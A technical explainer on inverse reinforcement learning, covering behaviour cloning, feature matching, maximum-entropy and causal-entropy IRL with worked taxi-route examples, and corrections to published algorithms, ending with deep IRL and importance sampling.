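# Inferring reward functions from demonstrations and using them to constrain learned policies

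## Why infer a reward from demonstrations?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of machine-learning methods that use recorded behaviour to infer a reward function, a numerical score for situations and actions, that would account for that behaviour. Engineers use it when showing a machine what they want is easier than writing it down. For example, a taxi driver could let someone record a month of her rush-hour trips, but she would find it much harder to state how many extra minutes she will accept to avoid a toll. The recorded trips are demonstrations, and IRL tries to recover the trade-offs behind them.

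### From reward to policy, and back

The usual mathematical framework is the Markov decision process. It has states, which for the driver are the junctions she might reach, and actions, which are the turns she can take at each junction. An action leads to a next state, sometimes with some randomness, since a road may turn out to be closed. A trajectory is a whole drive, including every junction and turn from start to finish. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. At the railway station, for example, it might give probability 0.7 to going straight on and 0.3 to turning left.

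The reward function assigns a number to each state or action, and higher is better. Suppose a driver's reward is −1 for each minute on the road and −4 for each toll. A 20-minute route without tolls then scores −20 and a 15-minute route with one toll scores −19, so the toll route is slightly better. Many formulations also discount the future by multiplying a reward $t$ steps from now by $\gamma^t$, where $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the −4 for a toll counts as −3.6 if the toll is one junction ahead and about −1.4 if it is ten junctions ahead. Setting $\gamma$ to 1 removes discounting, which suits a task with a definite end.

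Reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and finds the policy, such as a way of driving, that collects the most reward. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) works in the opposite direction. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) defines the problem as finding the reward that best explains a set of demonstrated trajectories, given a decision process with no reward function.

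A reward can be hard to write by hand. Arora and Doshi give the example of a car merging onto a busy motorway. A designer might award +1 for an action that brings the car's speed closer to that of the traffic and −1 for one that does the opposite. This leaves out the gap to the cars in front and behind, so the designer adds a term for the gap, then has to weigh it against the first, and so on. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) wrote that they could drive competently but did not believe they could write down a reward for driving well. They reported that, in practice, engineers adjust the reward by hand until the behaviour looks right.

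### Copying the actions instead

A simpler way to use demonstrations is to skip the reward and learn the policy directly. Behaviour cloning treats every recorded pair of state and action as an example for supervised learning and picks the policy that makes the recorded actions most probable. It does this by maximising the average of $\log \pi(a \mid s)$ over the recorded pairs, where $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the policy gives to action $a$ in state $s$. The method can work. ALVINN, a road-following neural network that Dean Pomerleau built at Carnegie Mellon University in the late 1980s, learned to steer from camera images with a single hidden layer of five units. Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues (2018), in *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning*, count its drive across North America among the field's early successes.

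Pomerleau also ran into the main weakness of cloning. A good driver stays on the road, so the recordings contain almost no examples of getting back onto it. After a small mistake, a cloned policy may reach a state that the demonstrator never visited. Its next action there is less reliable and can take it even further from the demonstrated states. Researchers call this compounding error.

Suppose a clone of the taxi driver takes a wrong turn at 1 in 100 of the junctions she used. If one wrong turn didn't make others more likely, a drive of 100 junctions would contain one on average. But suppose, pessimistically, that the first wrong turn puts the clone on streets with no recordings, and that every turn after it is wrong too. The average then rises to about 37. For a drive of 20 junctions it is about 2, so making the drive five times as long leads to nearly nineteen times as many wrong turns.

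Theorists disagree mainly about which settings make cloning errors compound. For robot control, a theorem in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) shows that an ordinary supervised-learning error can grow as fast as $2^H$ over $H$ steps. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) cites work by Foster and colleagues in which, with discrete states and actions, changing the loss function alone could remove the penalty for long tasks. It contrasts this with a result by Simchowitz and colleagues that no change to the learning procedure avoids exponential growth in continuous control. The milder result is the relevant one for route choice and text, since junctions and words are discrete. That result is conditional, however, because experiments in *To Distill or Decide?* (2025)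 suggest that cloning deteriorates with length mainly when the learner's class of policies cannot represent what the expert does, and less because the demonstrations are few.

More help from the expert also reduces the problem. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed DAgger (dataset aggregation). It runs the learned policy, asks the expert for the right action in the states the policy reached, adds the answers to the data and trains again. It beat earlier methods at steering a car in the racing game Super Tux Kart and at playing Super Mario Bros. However, the taxi driver must remain available to correct the learner, so old recordings are not enough. Cloning is still useful. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, cites cases where policies trained on recorded human demonstrations solved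 tasks that the competing reinforcement-learning methods could not.

### What a reward adds

If the city closes a bridge that the taxi driver crossed every day, her recorded turns near it become useless, and a policy cloned from them has no examples of what to do instead. Her reward function, if someone has recovered it, still applies. A route planner given that reward and the new map can find the detour that best fits her preferences, even through junctions she never used. Arora and Doshi, following Stuart Russell, who introduced IRL under that name in 1998, argue more generally that even a small change in how the environment responds to actions can make a policy unusable while leaving the reward intact. Osa and colleagues describe a four-legged robot whose designers recovered a reward for foot placement from expert demonstrations, which let the robot plan its steps on terrain unlike that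 in the demonstrations.

A person can also read a reward, at least when it is a short list of weights. An engineer who finds a positive weight next to "collisions" knows before the car moves that something has gone wrong.

To gain these two advantages, IRL usually needs a model of the environment or the freedom to experiment in it, neither of which cloning needs. IRL has this requirement because testing a candidate reward means working out what behaviour it would produce.

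### Ng and Russell's problem

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first systematic treatment of inferring a reward from demonstrations. They characterised all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal, then derived three algorithms. Two assume the observer knows the whole policy, and the third handles the more realistic case where the observer has only a finite set of recorded trajectories.

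Many different reward functions explain the same behaviour. Even a reward of zero everywhere does, because it makes every route equally good, so the driver's route counts as optimal.

Ng and Russell used a rule of thumb to choose among the rewards that fit, preferring one that makes the observed policy beat its alternatives by as wide a margin as possible. Computers can find such a reward efficiently by solving a linear program, a kind of optimisation problem, but it is not guaranteed to be the reward the demonstrator actually had.

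### Matching features is enough

Abbeel and Ng developed a method that works despite the ambiguity. They assumed that the unknown reward is a weighted sum of features the designer can measure, $R(s) = w \cdot \phi(s)$, where $\phi(s)$ lists the features of a state and $w$ holds the weights. A policy's expected total reward is then $w \cdot \mu(\pi)$, where $\mu(\pi)$ denotes the policy's feature expectations, the (discounted) totals of each feature averaged over the trajectories it produces.

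Suppose again, without discounting, that the taxi driver's trips to the airport average 12 miles of motorway, 3 miles of side streets and 1 toll. If her reward weights, which the imitator doesn't know, are −1, −2 and −4, her average reward is −22. Any other policy with the same three averages also gets −22, whatever roads it uses. If her weights are instead −1, −5 and 0, both get −27. An imitator who matches the averages therefore gets the same average reward as the driver without learning her weights.

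Near matches are nearly as good. Writing $\mu_E$ for the expert's feature expectations, Abbeel and Ng show that

$$|w \cdot \mu(\pi) - w \cdot \mu_E| \le \|w\| \, \|\mu(\pi) - \mu_E\| \le \epsilon$$

whenever the weights have length at most 1 and the two sets of feature expectations lie within $\epsilon$ of each other. The argument depends on the reward being linear in the chosen features. If the driver also cares about something that the list omits, such as a quiet road late at night, two policies can agree on every listed feature and still differ in her eyes. The shortfall is at worst proportional to the largest amount by which the omitted part changes the reward of any state, which is reassuring only if that part is small.

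Their algorithm finds such a policy by alternately guessing a reward and optimising it. It starts from an arbitrary policy and computes its feature expectations. It then looks for the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin. If that margin is below $\epsilon$, it stops. Otherwise it runs reinforcement learning with those weights, adds the resulting policy to the collection and repeats. A random choice among the collected policies, with suitable probabilities, then comes within $\epsilon$ of the expert's averages. The bounds on the number of rounds and demonstrations required grow with the number of features but don't depend on the number of states, which matters a good deal in a city with thousands of junctions.

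In a test on 128-by-128 grids, where 30% of moves failed and sent the agent in a random direction, the method needed far fewer trajectories than three simpler imitators to come close to the expert's performance. The comparison somewhat favors IRL, because the learner had a perfect planner and features that fitted the true reward exactly, while the most literal imitator moved at random in any cell it had not seen the expert visit.

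The second test was a motorway simulator. One of the authors drove for two minutes in each of five styles, some of them deliberately terrible, and the algorithm learned to reproduce each style from that single recording. For the "nice" style the demonstrator spent 60% of the time in the right lane, and so did the learned policy. These are some of the weights behind the learned policies:

| Demonstrated style | Collision | Left lane | Middle lane | Right lane |
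|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nice: avoid collisions, prefer the right lane | −0.077 | 0.008 | 0.008 | 0.032 |
| Nasty: hit as many cars as possible | 0.234 | 0.009 | 0.049 | 0.058 |
| Middle lane: ignore all other cars | 0.009 | −0.277 | 0.813 | −0.510 |

Most of these weights make sense, but the last row is a warning, because its slightly positive collision weight rewards collisions, although the demonstrator was only ignoring other cars. Abbeel and Ng state that their theory guarantees the policy's performance but guarantees nothing about the weights.

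### Text and image generators as policies

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) applies the same vocabulary to language models, which produce text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The state is the text so far, and an action is the choice of the next token. From "The color of the sky", the action "is" leads to "The color of the sky is", and the action "blue" then completes the sentence. The transition is deterministic because it only appends the chosen token. The model is the policy, since it gives a probability for every possible next token given the text so far. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If "is" has probability 0.8 and "blue" then has probability 0.5, the pair has probability 0.4.

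Training a model to predict the next token of human writing is behaviour cloning, with the writing as the demonstrations. This training includes no reward that scores an answer for being helpful, and Sun and van der Schaar argue that such a reward has to come from data.

Image generators can be described this way too. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it gradually. Its state is the current noisy image and the number of steps left, its action is to choose a slightly cleaner image, and the trajectory ends with the finished image.

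### Entropy and KL divergence

Two measures of probability distributions recur throughout the subject. Entropy measures how unpredictable a distribution is:

$$H(p) = -\sum_x p(x) \log p(x)$$

If the taxi driver takes the motorway half the time and the ring road and the city centre a quarter of the time each, the entropy of her route choice is $0.5 \times 1 + 0.25 \times 2 + 0.25 \times 2 = 1.5$ bits. It would be 0 if she always took the motorway, and would reach its maximum of about 1.58 if she chose evenly among the three routes. Many policies can share the same feature expectations, and *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2008) uses entropy to choose among them.

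KL divergence (after Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler) measures how far one distribution, $p$, has moved from another, $q$:

$$D(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_x p(x) \log \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are equal. Let $q$ be the driver's old habits, with the motorway at one half, and let $p$ be a new habit of always taking the motorway. The divergence of new from old is $1 \times \log_2(1/0.5) = 1$ bit. The order matters, since the divergence of old from new is infinite. The old habits include routes to which the new habit gives zero probability. For a text generator, the sum runs over whole answers, $q$ is the base model (the generator before it is constrained), and $p$ is the constrained generator. A finite divergence of $p$ from $q$ means that the constrained generator produces only answers that the base model could already have produced, with different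 probabilities.

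## How does maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning recover a reward?

Suppose the taxi driver has three routes from the station to the hospital. They take the same time and differ only in whether they have zero, one or two left turns. Over a month, her trips average 0.5 left turns. An imitator has to match that average but can do so in many ways. It could split its trips evenly between the no-turn and one-turn routes, or take the no-turn route three times in four and the two-turn route the rest of the time. In general, it can give the two-turn route any probability $p$ from 0 to 0.25 if it gives the one-turn route $0.5 - 2p$ and the no-turn route $0.5 + p$.

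Assuming that she always drives optimally doesn't help. If her weight on a left turn is negative, the best policy is to take the no-turn route every time, and if it is positive, the two-turn route every time. Only a weight of zero makes her mixture optimal, but it makes every other mixture optimal too. Brian Ziebart and three colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University noted in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that this kind of problem often arises because real demonstrations are imperfect and a planner's model of the world leaves things out. Their method instead assumes that the driver takes better routes more often than worse ones.

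### The least committed forecast

The method follows a principle that the physicist Edwin Jaynes proposed in 1957, which is to choose the distribution with the highest entropy among all those that fit the data. For the hospital trips, that distribution gives the three routes probabilities of 0.616, 0.268 and 0.116. Its entropy is 1.30 bits, compared with 1 bit for the even split between two routes and 0.81 bits for the three-in-four mixture.

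Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, mention a justification from game theory. A forecast is scored by its log loss, which is $-\log_2$ of the probability it gave to the route she actually took. An adversary chooses her true habits, subject only to the average of 0.5 left turns. The maximum-entropy forecast loses 1.30 bits a trip on average whatever the adversary chooses, and no other forecast has a smaller worst-case average loss. The even split does well if it is right, but its loss is infinite if she ever takes the two-turn route, because it gives that route zero probability.

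This is a good argument for forecasting cautiously. It is not evidence that drivers choose routes this way, which only data can show.

### From entropy to reward weights

Write $f(\tau)$ for the feature totals of a trajectory $\tau$, such as its number of left turns, and $\tilde f$ for the averages in the demonstrations. The problem is to find the distribution $P$ that solves

$$\max_P \; -\sum_\tau P(\tau)\log P(\tau) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_\tau P(\tau) f(\tau) = \tilde f \;\text{ and }\; \sum_\tau P(\tau) = 1.$$

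The standard way to handle such constraints is to give each one a multiplier, a price for violating it, and add the priced violations to the objective. With a multiplier $\theta$ for each feature and $\lambda$ for the total probability, the objective becomes

$$-\sum_\tau P(\tau)\log P(\tau) + \theta \cdot \Big(\sum_\tau P(\tau) f(\tau) - \tilde f\Big) + \lambda \Big(\sum_\tau P(\tau) - 1\Big).$$

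At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each $P(\tau)$ is zero, so

$$-\log P(\tau) - 1 + \theta \cdot f(\tau) + \lambda = 0.$$

Solving for $P(\tau)$, and choosing $\lambda$ so that the probabilities add up to 1, gives

$$P(\tau) = \frac{e^{\theta \cdot f(\tau)}}{Z(\theta)}, \qquad Z(\theta) = \sum_{\tau'} e^{\theta \cdot f(\tau')}.$$

The sum $Z(\theta)$ is the partition function. The exponent $\theta \cdot f(\tau)$ is a weighted sum of features, the form that Abbeel and Ng assumed for the total reward. The multipliers are therefore the reward weights, although the original problem did not include a reward. Trajectories with equal reward are equally probable, and one extra unit of reward makes a trajectory $e \approx 2.72$ times as probable. *Bridging Control, Inference, Transport, and Thermodynamics* (2026) states this result for any maximum-entropy problem whose constraints fix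 averages, not just the driving example.

The hospital example has one weight, $\theta$ per left turn, and the three routes have probabilities proportional to $1$, $e^\theta$ and $e^{2\theta}$. Writing $x = e^\theta$ and setting the average number of left turns to 0.5 gives $3x^2 + x - 1 = 0$. The positive solution is $x \approx 0.434$, so $\theta \approx -0.834$. Each left turn multiplies a route's probability by 0.434. Dividing 1, 0.434 and 0.189 by their sum gives the probabilities above, and the average number of left turns is $0.268 + 2 \times 0.116 = 0.5$, as required.

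The all-zero reward, which troubled Ng and Russell, is no longer a solution. With a weight of zero, the model predicts that she takes each route a third of the time and averages one left turn per trip, which doesn't match her observed trips.

### Fitting the weights

A real problem has too many features and routes for a quadratic equation, so a computer improves the weights step by step. The average log-probability of the demonstrations is

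$$\ell(\theta) = \theta \cdot \tilde f - \log Z(\theta).$$

Differentiating $\log Z(\theta)$ gives the average features that the model expects, so

$$\nabla \ell(\theta) = \tilde f - \sum_\tau P(\tau) f(\tau).$$

The gradient is the demonstrated features minus the expected features. If the model expects more left turns than the driver makes, the weight on left turns goes down. At weight 0 the model expects 1 left turn, she makes 0.5, and the gradient is −0.5. Adding the gradient to the weight each time gives this sequence:

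| Weight | Expected left turns | Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | −0.500 |
| −0.500 | 0.680 | −0.180 |
| −0.680 | 0.579 | −0.079 |
| −0.758 | 0.538 | −0.038 |
| −0.834 (limit) | 0.500 | 0 |

When each action has only one possible outcome, every local maximum of $\ell$ is a global maximum. Gleave and Toyer show that maximising likelihood and maximising entropy lead to the same updates when the reward is linear. Likelihood can also be maximised with a non-linear reward, such as a neural network. The feature-matching justification no longer applies in that case, but they report that the method still appears to work well in practice.

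With finite data, an exact match can still be impossible. If the driver happened to make no left turns during the month, no finite weight would produce an average of zero, and fitting would push the weight towards minus infinity. The usual remedy is to require only an approximate match. Miroslav Dudík and Robert Schapire showed in 2006 that allowing this tolerance is equivalent to penalising the absolute size of the weights. With a tolerance of 0.1 left turns, the weight would stop at about −2.38. Ziebart's team used an optimisation algorithm with a similar effect.

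### What the match guarantees

If the demonstrator's reward is linear in the listed features, a learner that matches her feature averages also earns the same average reward, as Abbeel and Ng showed. This guarantee requires matching her true long-run averages, but the learner has only a sample. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* bounds the sampling error, and the bound grows only with the logarithm of the number of features.

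The assumption that reward is linear in the features can fail even when the list contains the right feature. Suppose one left turn doesn't affect her reward but a second lowers it by 1, so she splits her trips evenly between the no-turn and one-turn routes. She still averages 0.5 left turns, so the fitted model is the same as before. Her trips earn an average reward of 0, while the model's earn −0.116 because it takes the two-turn route 11.6% of the time. Adding a feature for "two or more left turns" would fix this, but a designer has to identify that feature first.

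### Counting routes without listing them

Computing the gradient requires the model's expected features. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* calculates them with two passes over the road network, a technique close to one that researchers use to label sequences of words. This avoids listing every route, which would be impractical in a city because two choices at each of 20 junctions already produce more than a million routes.

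The hospital trips can come from a network with two junctions, A and B. At A, the driver can go straight on to the hospital or turn left to B. At B, she can reach the hospital by going straight on or turning left. The three routes therefore have zero, one and two left turns.

The backward pass starts at the destination and computes a number $Z_s$ for each place $s$, the sum of exponentiated rewards over all the ways of finishing the trip from there:

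1. The hospital gets $Z = 1$, since the trip is over.
2. Junction B gets $1 + 0.434 = 1.434$, which is 1 for going straight and 0.434 for turning left.
3. Junction A gets $1 + 0.434 \times 1.434 = 1.623$. This is the partition function for the whole trip, without a list of routes.

An action's probability is its share of the total at its junction. At A, the driver goes straight with probability $1/1.623 = 0.616$ and turns left with probability 0.384. At B, the probabilities are 0.697 and 0.303.

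The forward pass starts at the origin and computes the probability of reaching each point in the network. She is at A with probability 1, so she reaches B with probability 0.384 and turns left there with probability $0.384 \times 0.303 = 0.116$. The expected number of left turns is $0.384 + 0.116 = 0.5$. Adding up expected visits this way gives every feature's average, and so the gradient. The published algorithm places the reward on states instead of turns and runs both passes for a large fixed number of steps, but the arithmetic is the same.

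If routes can contain loops, the partition function can be infinite even when every loop has a negative reward. Suppose there are two ways to drive round a block and return to the same junction, each with a reward of −0.5. Every extra loop doubles the number of routes and multiplies the weight of each by $e^{-0.5} = 0.607$, so their total weight grows by a factor of 1.21 each time and the sum diverges. At a reward of −1 per loop, the factor is 0.74 and the sum converges. A limit on trip length or a discount prevents the problem. Ziebart's team also point out that the partition function is finite at the best-fitting reward weights when all the demonstrations end after finitely many steps.

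### Whole routes or single turns

Some earlier probabilistic methods assigned probabilities one action at a time, making the probability of each action proportional to the exponential of the best total reward still available after it. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* uses three equally good paths between two places to show how this differs from the maximum-entropy method. Path 3 separates from the others at the first junction, and paths 1 and 2 separate later.

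A model that normalises separately at each junction assigns a probability of 50% to each of the two equally good options at the first junction. The second junction splits one of those halves, so path 3 gets 50% and paths 1 and 2 get 25% each. The maximum-entropy model gives each path a third. Its backward pass counts two ways to finish after one of the first junction's options and one after the other, so those options get two thirds and one third.

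The local model can even rank routes in the wrong order. If path 3 has a reward of −0.2 and the other two have 0, the local model still gives path 3 a probability of 45% and each better path 27%. The maximum-entropy model gives path 3 29% and the others 35.5% each. The local model gives too little probability to paths through parts of the network with many branches, a problem researchers call label bias. A learner that fits rewards with such a model would have to distort them to compensate.

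Equal thirds aren't always sensible, though. If paths 1 and 2 differ only in which side of a small square they pass, most people would call them one route, and a better forecast would give them 25% each and the third path 50%. Maximum entropy over paths counts every distinct path as a separate alternative, so drawing the map in finer detail can change its predictions.

### Pittsburgh's taxi drivers

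Ziebart's team tested the method on GPS traces they collected from 25 Yellow Cab drivers over 12 weeks, at all times of day. The traces covered more than 100,000 miles and 3,000 hours of driving. The team fitted them to a map of the area around Pittsburgh, cut them into about 13,000 trips, and discarded roughly 30% of the trips as too short, too circular or too noisy. They trained on a fifth of the remaining trips, about 1,850, and tested on the other 7,403.

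The network had over 300,000 road segments as states and 900,000 possible moves between them as actions. Each destination was a state where the trip ended and penalties stopped. The team assumed that drivers weigh roads the same way wherever they are going, so it could learn one set of weights from trips to different destinations. The 22 features recorded miles driven by road type, speed category and number of lanes, plus the number of straight crossings and of ordinary and hard turns in each direction. To save time, the team compared each demonstrated trip with a set of reasonably good paths instead of every possible path.

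They compared the method with three alternatives. The first, fastest-route prediction, used road speeds and involved no learning. The second was maximum-margin planning, which Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) explain in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*. It looks for weights that score the expert's behaviour above each alternative, by a wider margin the more the alternative differs, and applies a penalty where this is impossible. The third was the locally normalised action-based model, which they tested using both its most probable path and the path that scored best under its learned weights. They gave every model the origin and destination of each test trip.

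| Model | Route distance matched | Trips with at least 90% matched | Average log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.38% | 43.12% | – |
| Maximum-margin planning | 75.29% | 46.56% | – |
| Action-based, most probable path | 77.30% | 50.37% | −7.91 |
| Action-based, cheapest path | 77.74% | 50.75% | – |
| Maximum entropy | 78.79% | 52.98% | −6.85 |

Maximum entropy's advantage in route prediction was modest, though the team reported that it was statistically significant on every measure. The method predicted almost all of the route for about 730 more of the 7,403 trips than the fastest-route rule did, but it beat the best action-based version by only about one percentage point of distance matched. Nearly half of the trips still departed from its prediction for more than a tenth of their length.

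The difference in log-probability is larger. If the logarithms are natural, the maximum-entropy model gave a typical real route nearly three times the probability that the action-based model did. The paper describes these routes as training data in its text but as withheld data in its table, so it is unclear how well this figure applies to new trips.

The team could also interpret the learned weights by converting them into seconds, with interstate driving at 65 miles per hour as the standard. This gave a time penalty for each type of turn and road. Each road segment also carried a fixed penalty of 1.4 seconds, which discouraged routes made of many short streets.

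Because the model gives probabilities to whole routes, it can also be used to predict where a driver is going. Suppose she has driven from A to B and is heading for one of two destinations that were equally likely at the start. The probability of each destination is then proportional to its partition function from B divided by its partition function from A. If the partition function rises from 0.3 to 0.6 for the western destination and falls from 0.5 to 0.1 for the eastern one, the ratios are 2 and 0.2, so the western destination has a probability of 91%. The team tested such predictions with five destinations around the city. *Navigate Like a Cabbie* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008), a companion paper on the taxi data, also predicted the driver's next turn.

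### When actions have uncertain outcomes

The Pittsburgh model assumed that a driver who chooses to turn left does turn left. The entropy of whole trajectories is the wrong quantity to maximise when an action's outcome is uncertain, as it is for a robot on a slippery floor or a driver heading for a bridge that may be up.

Gleave and Toyer split trajectory entropy into two parts, one from the agent's choices and one from the randomness of the environment. If roadworks send cars at random to one of four exits, the trajectories gain 2 bits of entropy even though the driver chose nothing. A method that maximises total entropy therefore favours places with random outcomes simply because they are random. Osa and colleagues call this a bonus and warn that it can produce policies that seek out the most unpredictable states.

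The 2008 paper handled random transitions with an approximation. It multiplied the exponentiated reward of each trajectory by the probabilities of the transitions in it:

$$P(\tau) \propto e^{\theta \cdot f(\tau)} \prod_t T(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t),$$

where $T$ is the probability that an action taken in one state leads to the next. The team presented this as reasonable when randomness has little effect on behaviour. When the effect is large, the formula produces reckless drivers.

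Suppose a safe road has a reward of −2. A shortcut over a bridge has a reward of 0 if the bridge is down and −10 if it is up, with equal chances, so it averages −5. The safe road gets a weight of $e^{-2} = 0.135$. Taking the shortcut gets a weight of $0.5 \times e^0 = 0.5$ when the bridge is down and almost zero when it is up. The model therefore predicts that drivers take the shortcut 79% of the time, although its average reward is much lower. Among those who take it, the model puts the chance of finding the bridge down above 99.99%, as if drivers could control the bridge's position. To explain a driver who sensibly avoids the bridge, the learned reward must include an extra penalty for crossing it.

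In 2010 Ziebart, Andrew Bagnell and Anind Dey proposed maximising causal entropy instead, which counts only the randomness of the agent's choices:

$$H(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[-\sum_t \log \pi_t(a_t \mid s_t)\Big].$$

"Causal" means that a choice may depend only on what has already happened. The driver at the junction doesn't yet know whether the bridge is up, so the model of her choice must not use that information. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026), which extends the principle to very large populations of interacting agents, uses "causal" in the same sense.

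Maximising causal entropy subject to the same feature constraints again makes the multipliers reward weights. Without discounting, the resulting policy satisfies

$$Q(s,a) = \theta \cdot \phi(s,a) + \mathbb{E}[V(s')], \qquad V(s) = \log \sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}, \qquad \pi(a \mid s) = e^{Q(s,a) - V(s)}.$$

Here $\phi(s,a)$ lists the features of taking action $a$ in state $s$, $Q$ is the value of that action, and $V$ is the value of the state. As in the backward pass, a computer calculates these values backwards from the end of the task. The causal version handles chance by averaging the values of the possible next states, which makes the bridge worth −5. The 2008 version averages their exponentials and then takes the logarithm, which gives −0.69 because the good outcome dominates the average. Changing the bridge's value from −0.69 to −5 lowers the predicted share of drivers who take it from 79%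 to 5%.

If every action has one certain outcome, there is nothing to average and the two methods agree, so the choice between them doesn't affect the Pittsburgh results. Economists derived much the same model in a different way. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), maximum causal entropy IRL is nearly identical to a standard family of economic models of sequential choice, under those models' usual assumptions.

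### A correction to the published algorithms

Snoswell, Singh and Ye returned to the 2008 model and found that its approximate formula has an exact justification. Their *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) replaces the maximum of entropy with a minimum of KL divergence. Let $q(\tau)$ be the weight that the environment's randomness alone gives to a trajectory, which is the product of its transition probabilities and the probability of its starting state. Among all distributions with the demonstrated feature averages, the one closest to $q$ is

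$$P(\tau) = \frac{q(\tau)\, e^{\theta \cdot f(\tau)}}{Z(\theta)}.$$

This is the 2008 formula. A different $q$ gives relative-entropy IRL, a related method that keeps the learned behaviour close to a baseline policy as well as to the environment.

They also found an error in the algorithm. The 2008 version and its 2010 revision do not in general compute the correct expected state visits for this distribution, and the gradient depends on those visits. They prove this with an environment where the starting state and the state after each action are drawn uniformly at random. If there are two states, with rewards of 0 and −1, the formula gives a probability of $1/(1 + e^{-1}) = 0.73$ of being in the better state at each step of a fixed-length trajectory. The published forward pass gives 0.5 regardless of the rewards.

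The value 0.5 is more realistic in one respect, because an agent in such an environment has no influence over where it goes. But a learner that fits the formula must use averages computed from that formula, or its gradient will point in the wrong direction. Correcting the calculation makes the 2008 model exact, but the model would still imprudently send 79% of drivers to the bridge.

The exact algorithm of Snoswell and colleagues instead multiplies, for each state and time step, the total weight of all partial trajectories leading there by the total weight of all continuations, then divides by the partition function. For junction B in the hospital example, that is $0.434 \times 1.434 / 1.623 = 0.384$, the same as before, since those turns involve no chance. Trajectories of different lengths would make the amount of calculation grow with the square of the longest trajectory's length. To avoid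 this, the algorithm adds an artificial final state where shorter trajectories stay, with zero reward, until the longest has finished.

The correction greatly improved the results on FrozenLake, a 16-state game in which a character crosses slippery ice. The researchers learned rewards from 50 demonstrations, found the best policy for each learned reward, and measured how much value that policy lost under the true reward, summed over all states. The exact algorithm's average loss was 55.2, against 634.0 for the 2008 version and 596.7 for the revision. The remaining loss came from failed games among the demonstrations, since even an optimal player reaches the goal in only about 82% of games. When the researchers kept only the successful games, the loss fell to zero. They left causal entropy out of this comparison, so it doesn't show which method to prefer when outcomes are random.

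They repeated the taxi experiment in Porto, Portugal, with 13,551 training trips and 5,808 test trips on a network of 292,604 road segments. The exact algorithm predicted routes best. The 2008 algorithm matched only about a tenth as much of the distance as the shortest path did. A model with random weights did about as badly, which suggests that the 2008 algorithm had learned almost nothing useful.

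That is hard to reconcile with its success in Pittsburgh, where the turns were just as certain. But the Pittsburgh team compared each trip with a limited class of good paths and included turns among the features, while the Porto test used 14 features of road segments and no turns. The Porto result therefore gives more reason to distrust the published passes on a large network than to doubt the Pittsburgh figures.

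Training each Porto model took about eight hours on a 24-core computer. The exact passes must visit every state at every time step. This is feasible for a city's roads but not for a robot arm whose joints can take any angle, so researchers use sampling there instead.

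## How is a reward learned when the possible behaviours cannot be enumerated?

A robot arm with seven joints has far too many states for the forward and backward passes. Its state consists of the angle and speed of every joint, and dividing each of these 14 quantities into only ten ranges produces 100 trillion states. The partition function becomes an integral over every motion the arm could make, which no computer can evaluate exactly. The passes also require the probability of each outcome of each action, which engineers rarely know for an arm pouring almonds or sliding a plate into a rack.

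Relying on hand-chosen features is a separate limitation, because they can miss preferences like those of the driver who minds only her second left turn. Researchers overcame this limitation while still planning exactly.

### A neural network in place of the weights

Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner (2015), in *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the weighted sum with a neural network that takes the features of a state and outputs its reward. The chain rule splits the gradient of the log-probability into two factors:

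$$\nabla_\theta \ell = \sum_s \big(\mu_D(s) - \mathbb{E}[\mu(s)]\big)\, \nabla_\theta r_\theta(s).$$

Here $\mu_D(s)$ is how often the demonstrator visits state $s$, and $\mathbb{E}[\mu(s)]$ is the frequency the model predicts. The first factor is the familiar gap between demonstrated and expected behaviour, measured in visits instead of features. The second comes from backpropagation, the standard method for computing how each parameter of a network affects its output. If the driver passes a junction 0.5 times per trip and the model predicts 0.3, the gap is +0.2. Training then adjusts the network to raise that junction's reward, and the rewards of junctions with similar features tend to rise with it. With a single linear layer, the update reduces to Ziebart's original rule.

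One test used a grid of cells randomly coloured red or blue. A cell's reward was positive if exactly four of the nine cells in the block around it were blue, negative if exactly five were, and zero otherwise. A linear reward adds a fixed amount for each blue cell, so it can't rise at four and fall at five. The network reconstructed the reward accurately, even though 30% of the demonstrated actions were random. It beat a Gaussian process, which gives similar rewards to states with similar features. That is a poor assumption when changing one cell's colour can turn a good state into a bad one. On an older benchmark with smoother rewards, the Gaussian process needed fewer demonstrations, and the network caught up only as more were added.

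These grids were small enough for exact planning, which has to be repeated after every change to the network. The method allows a more flexible reward function, but the partition function is as hard to compute as before.

### Estimating the partition function from samples

A sum that is too long to calculate can still be estimated. Let $q(\tau)$ be the probability that some sampling policy produces trajectory $\tau$. Multiplying and dividing each term by $q(\tau)$ turns the partition function into an average over that policy's trajectories:

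$$Z = \sum_\tau q(\tau)\,\frac{e^{r(\tau)}}{q(\tau)} \approx \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} w_j, \qquad w_j = \frac{e^{r(\tau_j)}}{q(\tau_j)}.$$

This is importance sampling. The division corrects for uneven sampling, since a route that the sampler draws twice as often counts half as much each time.

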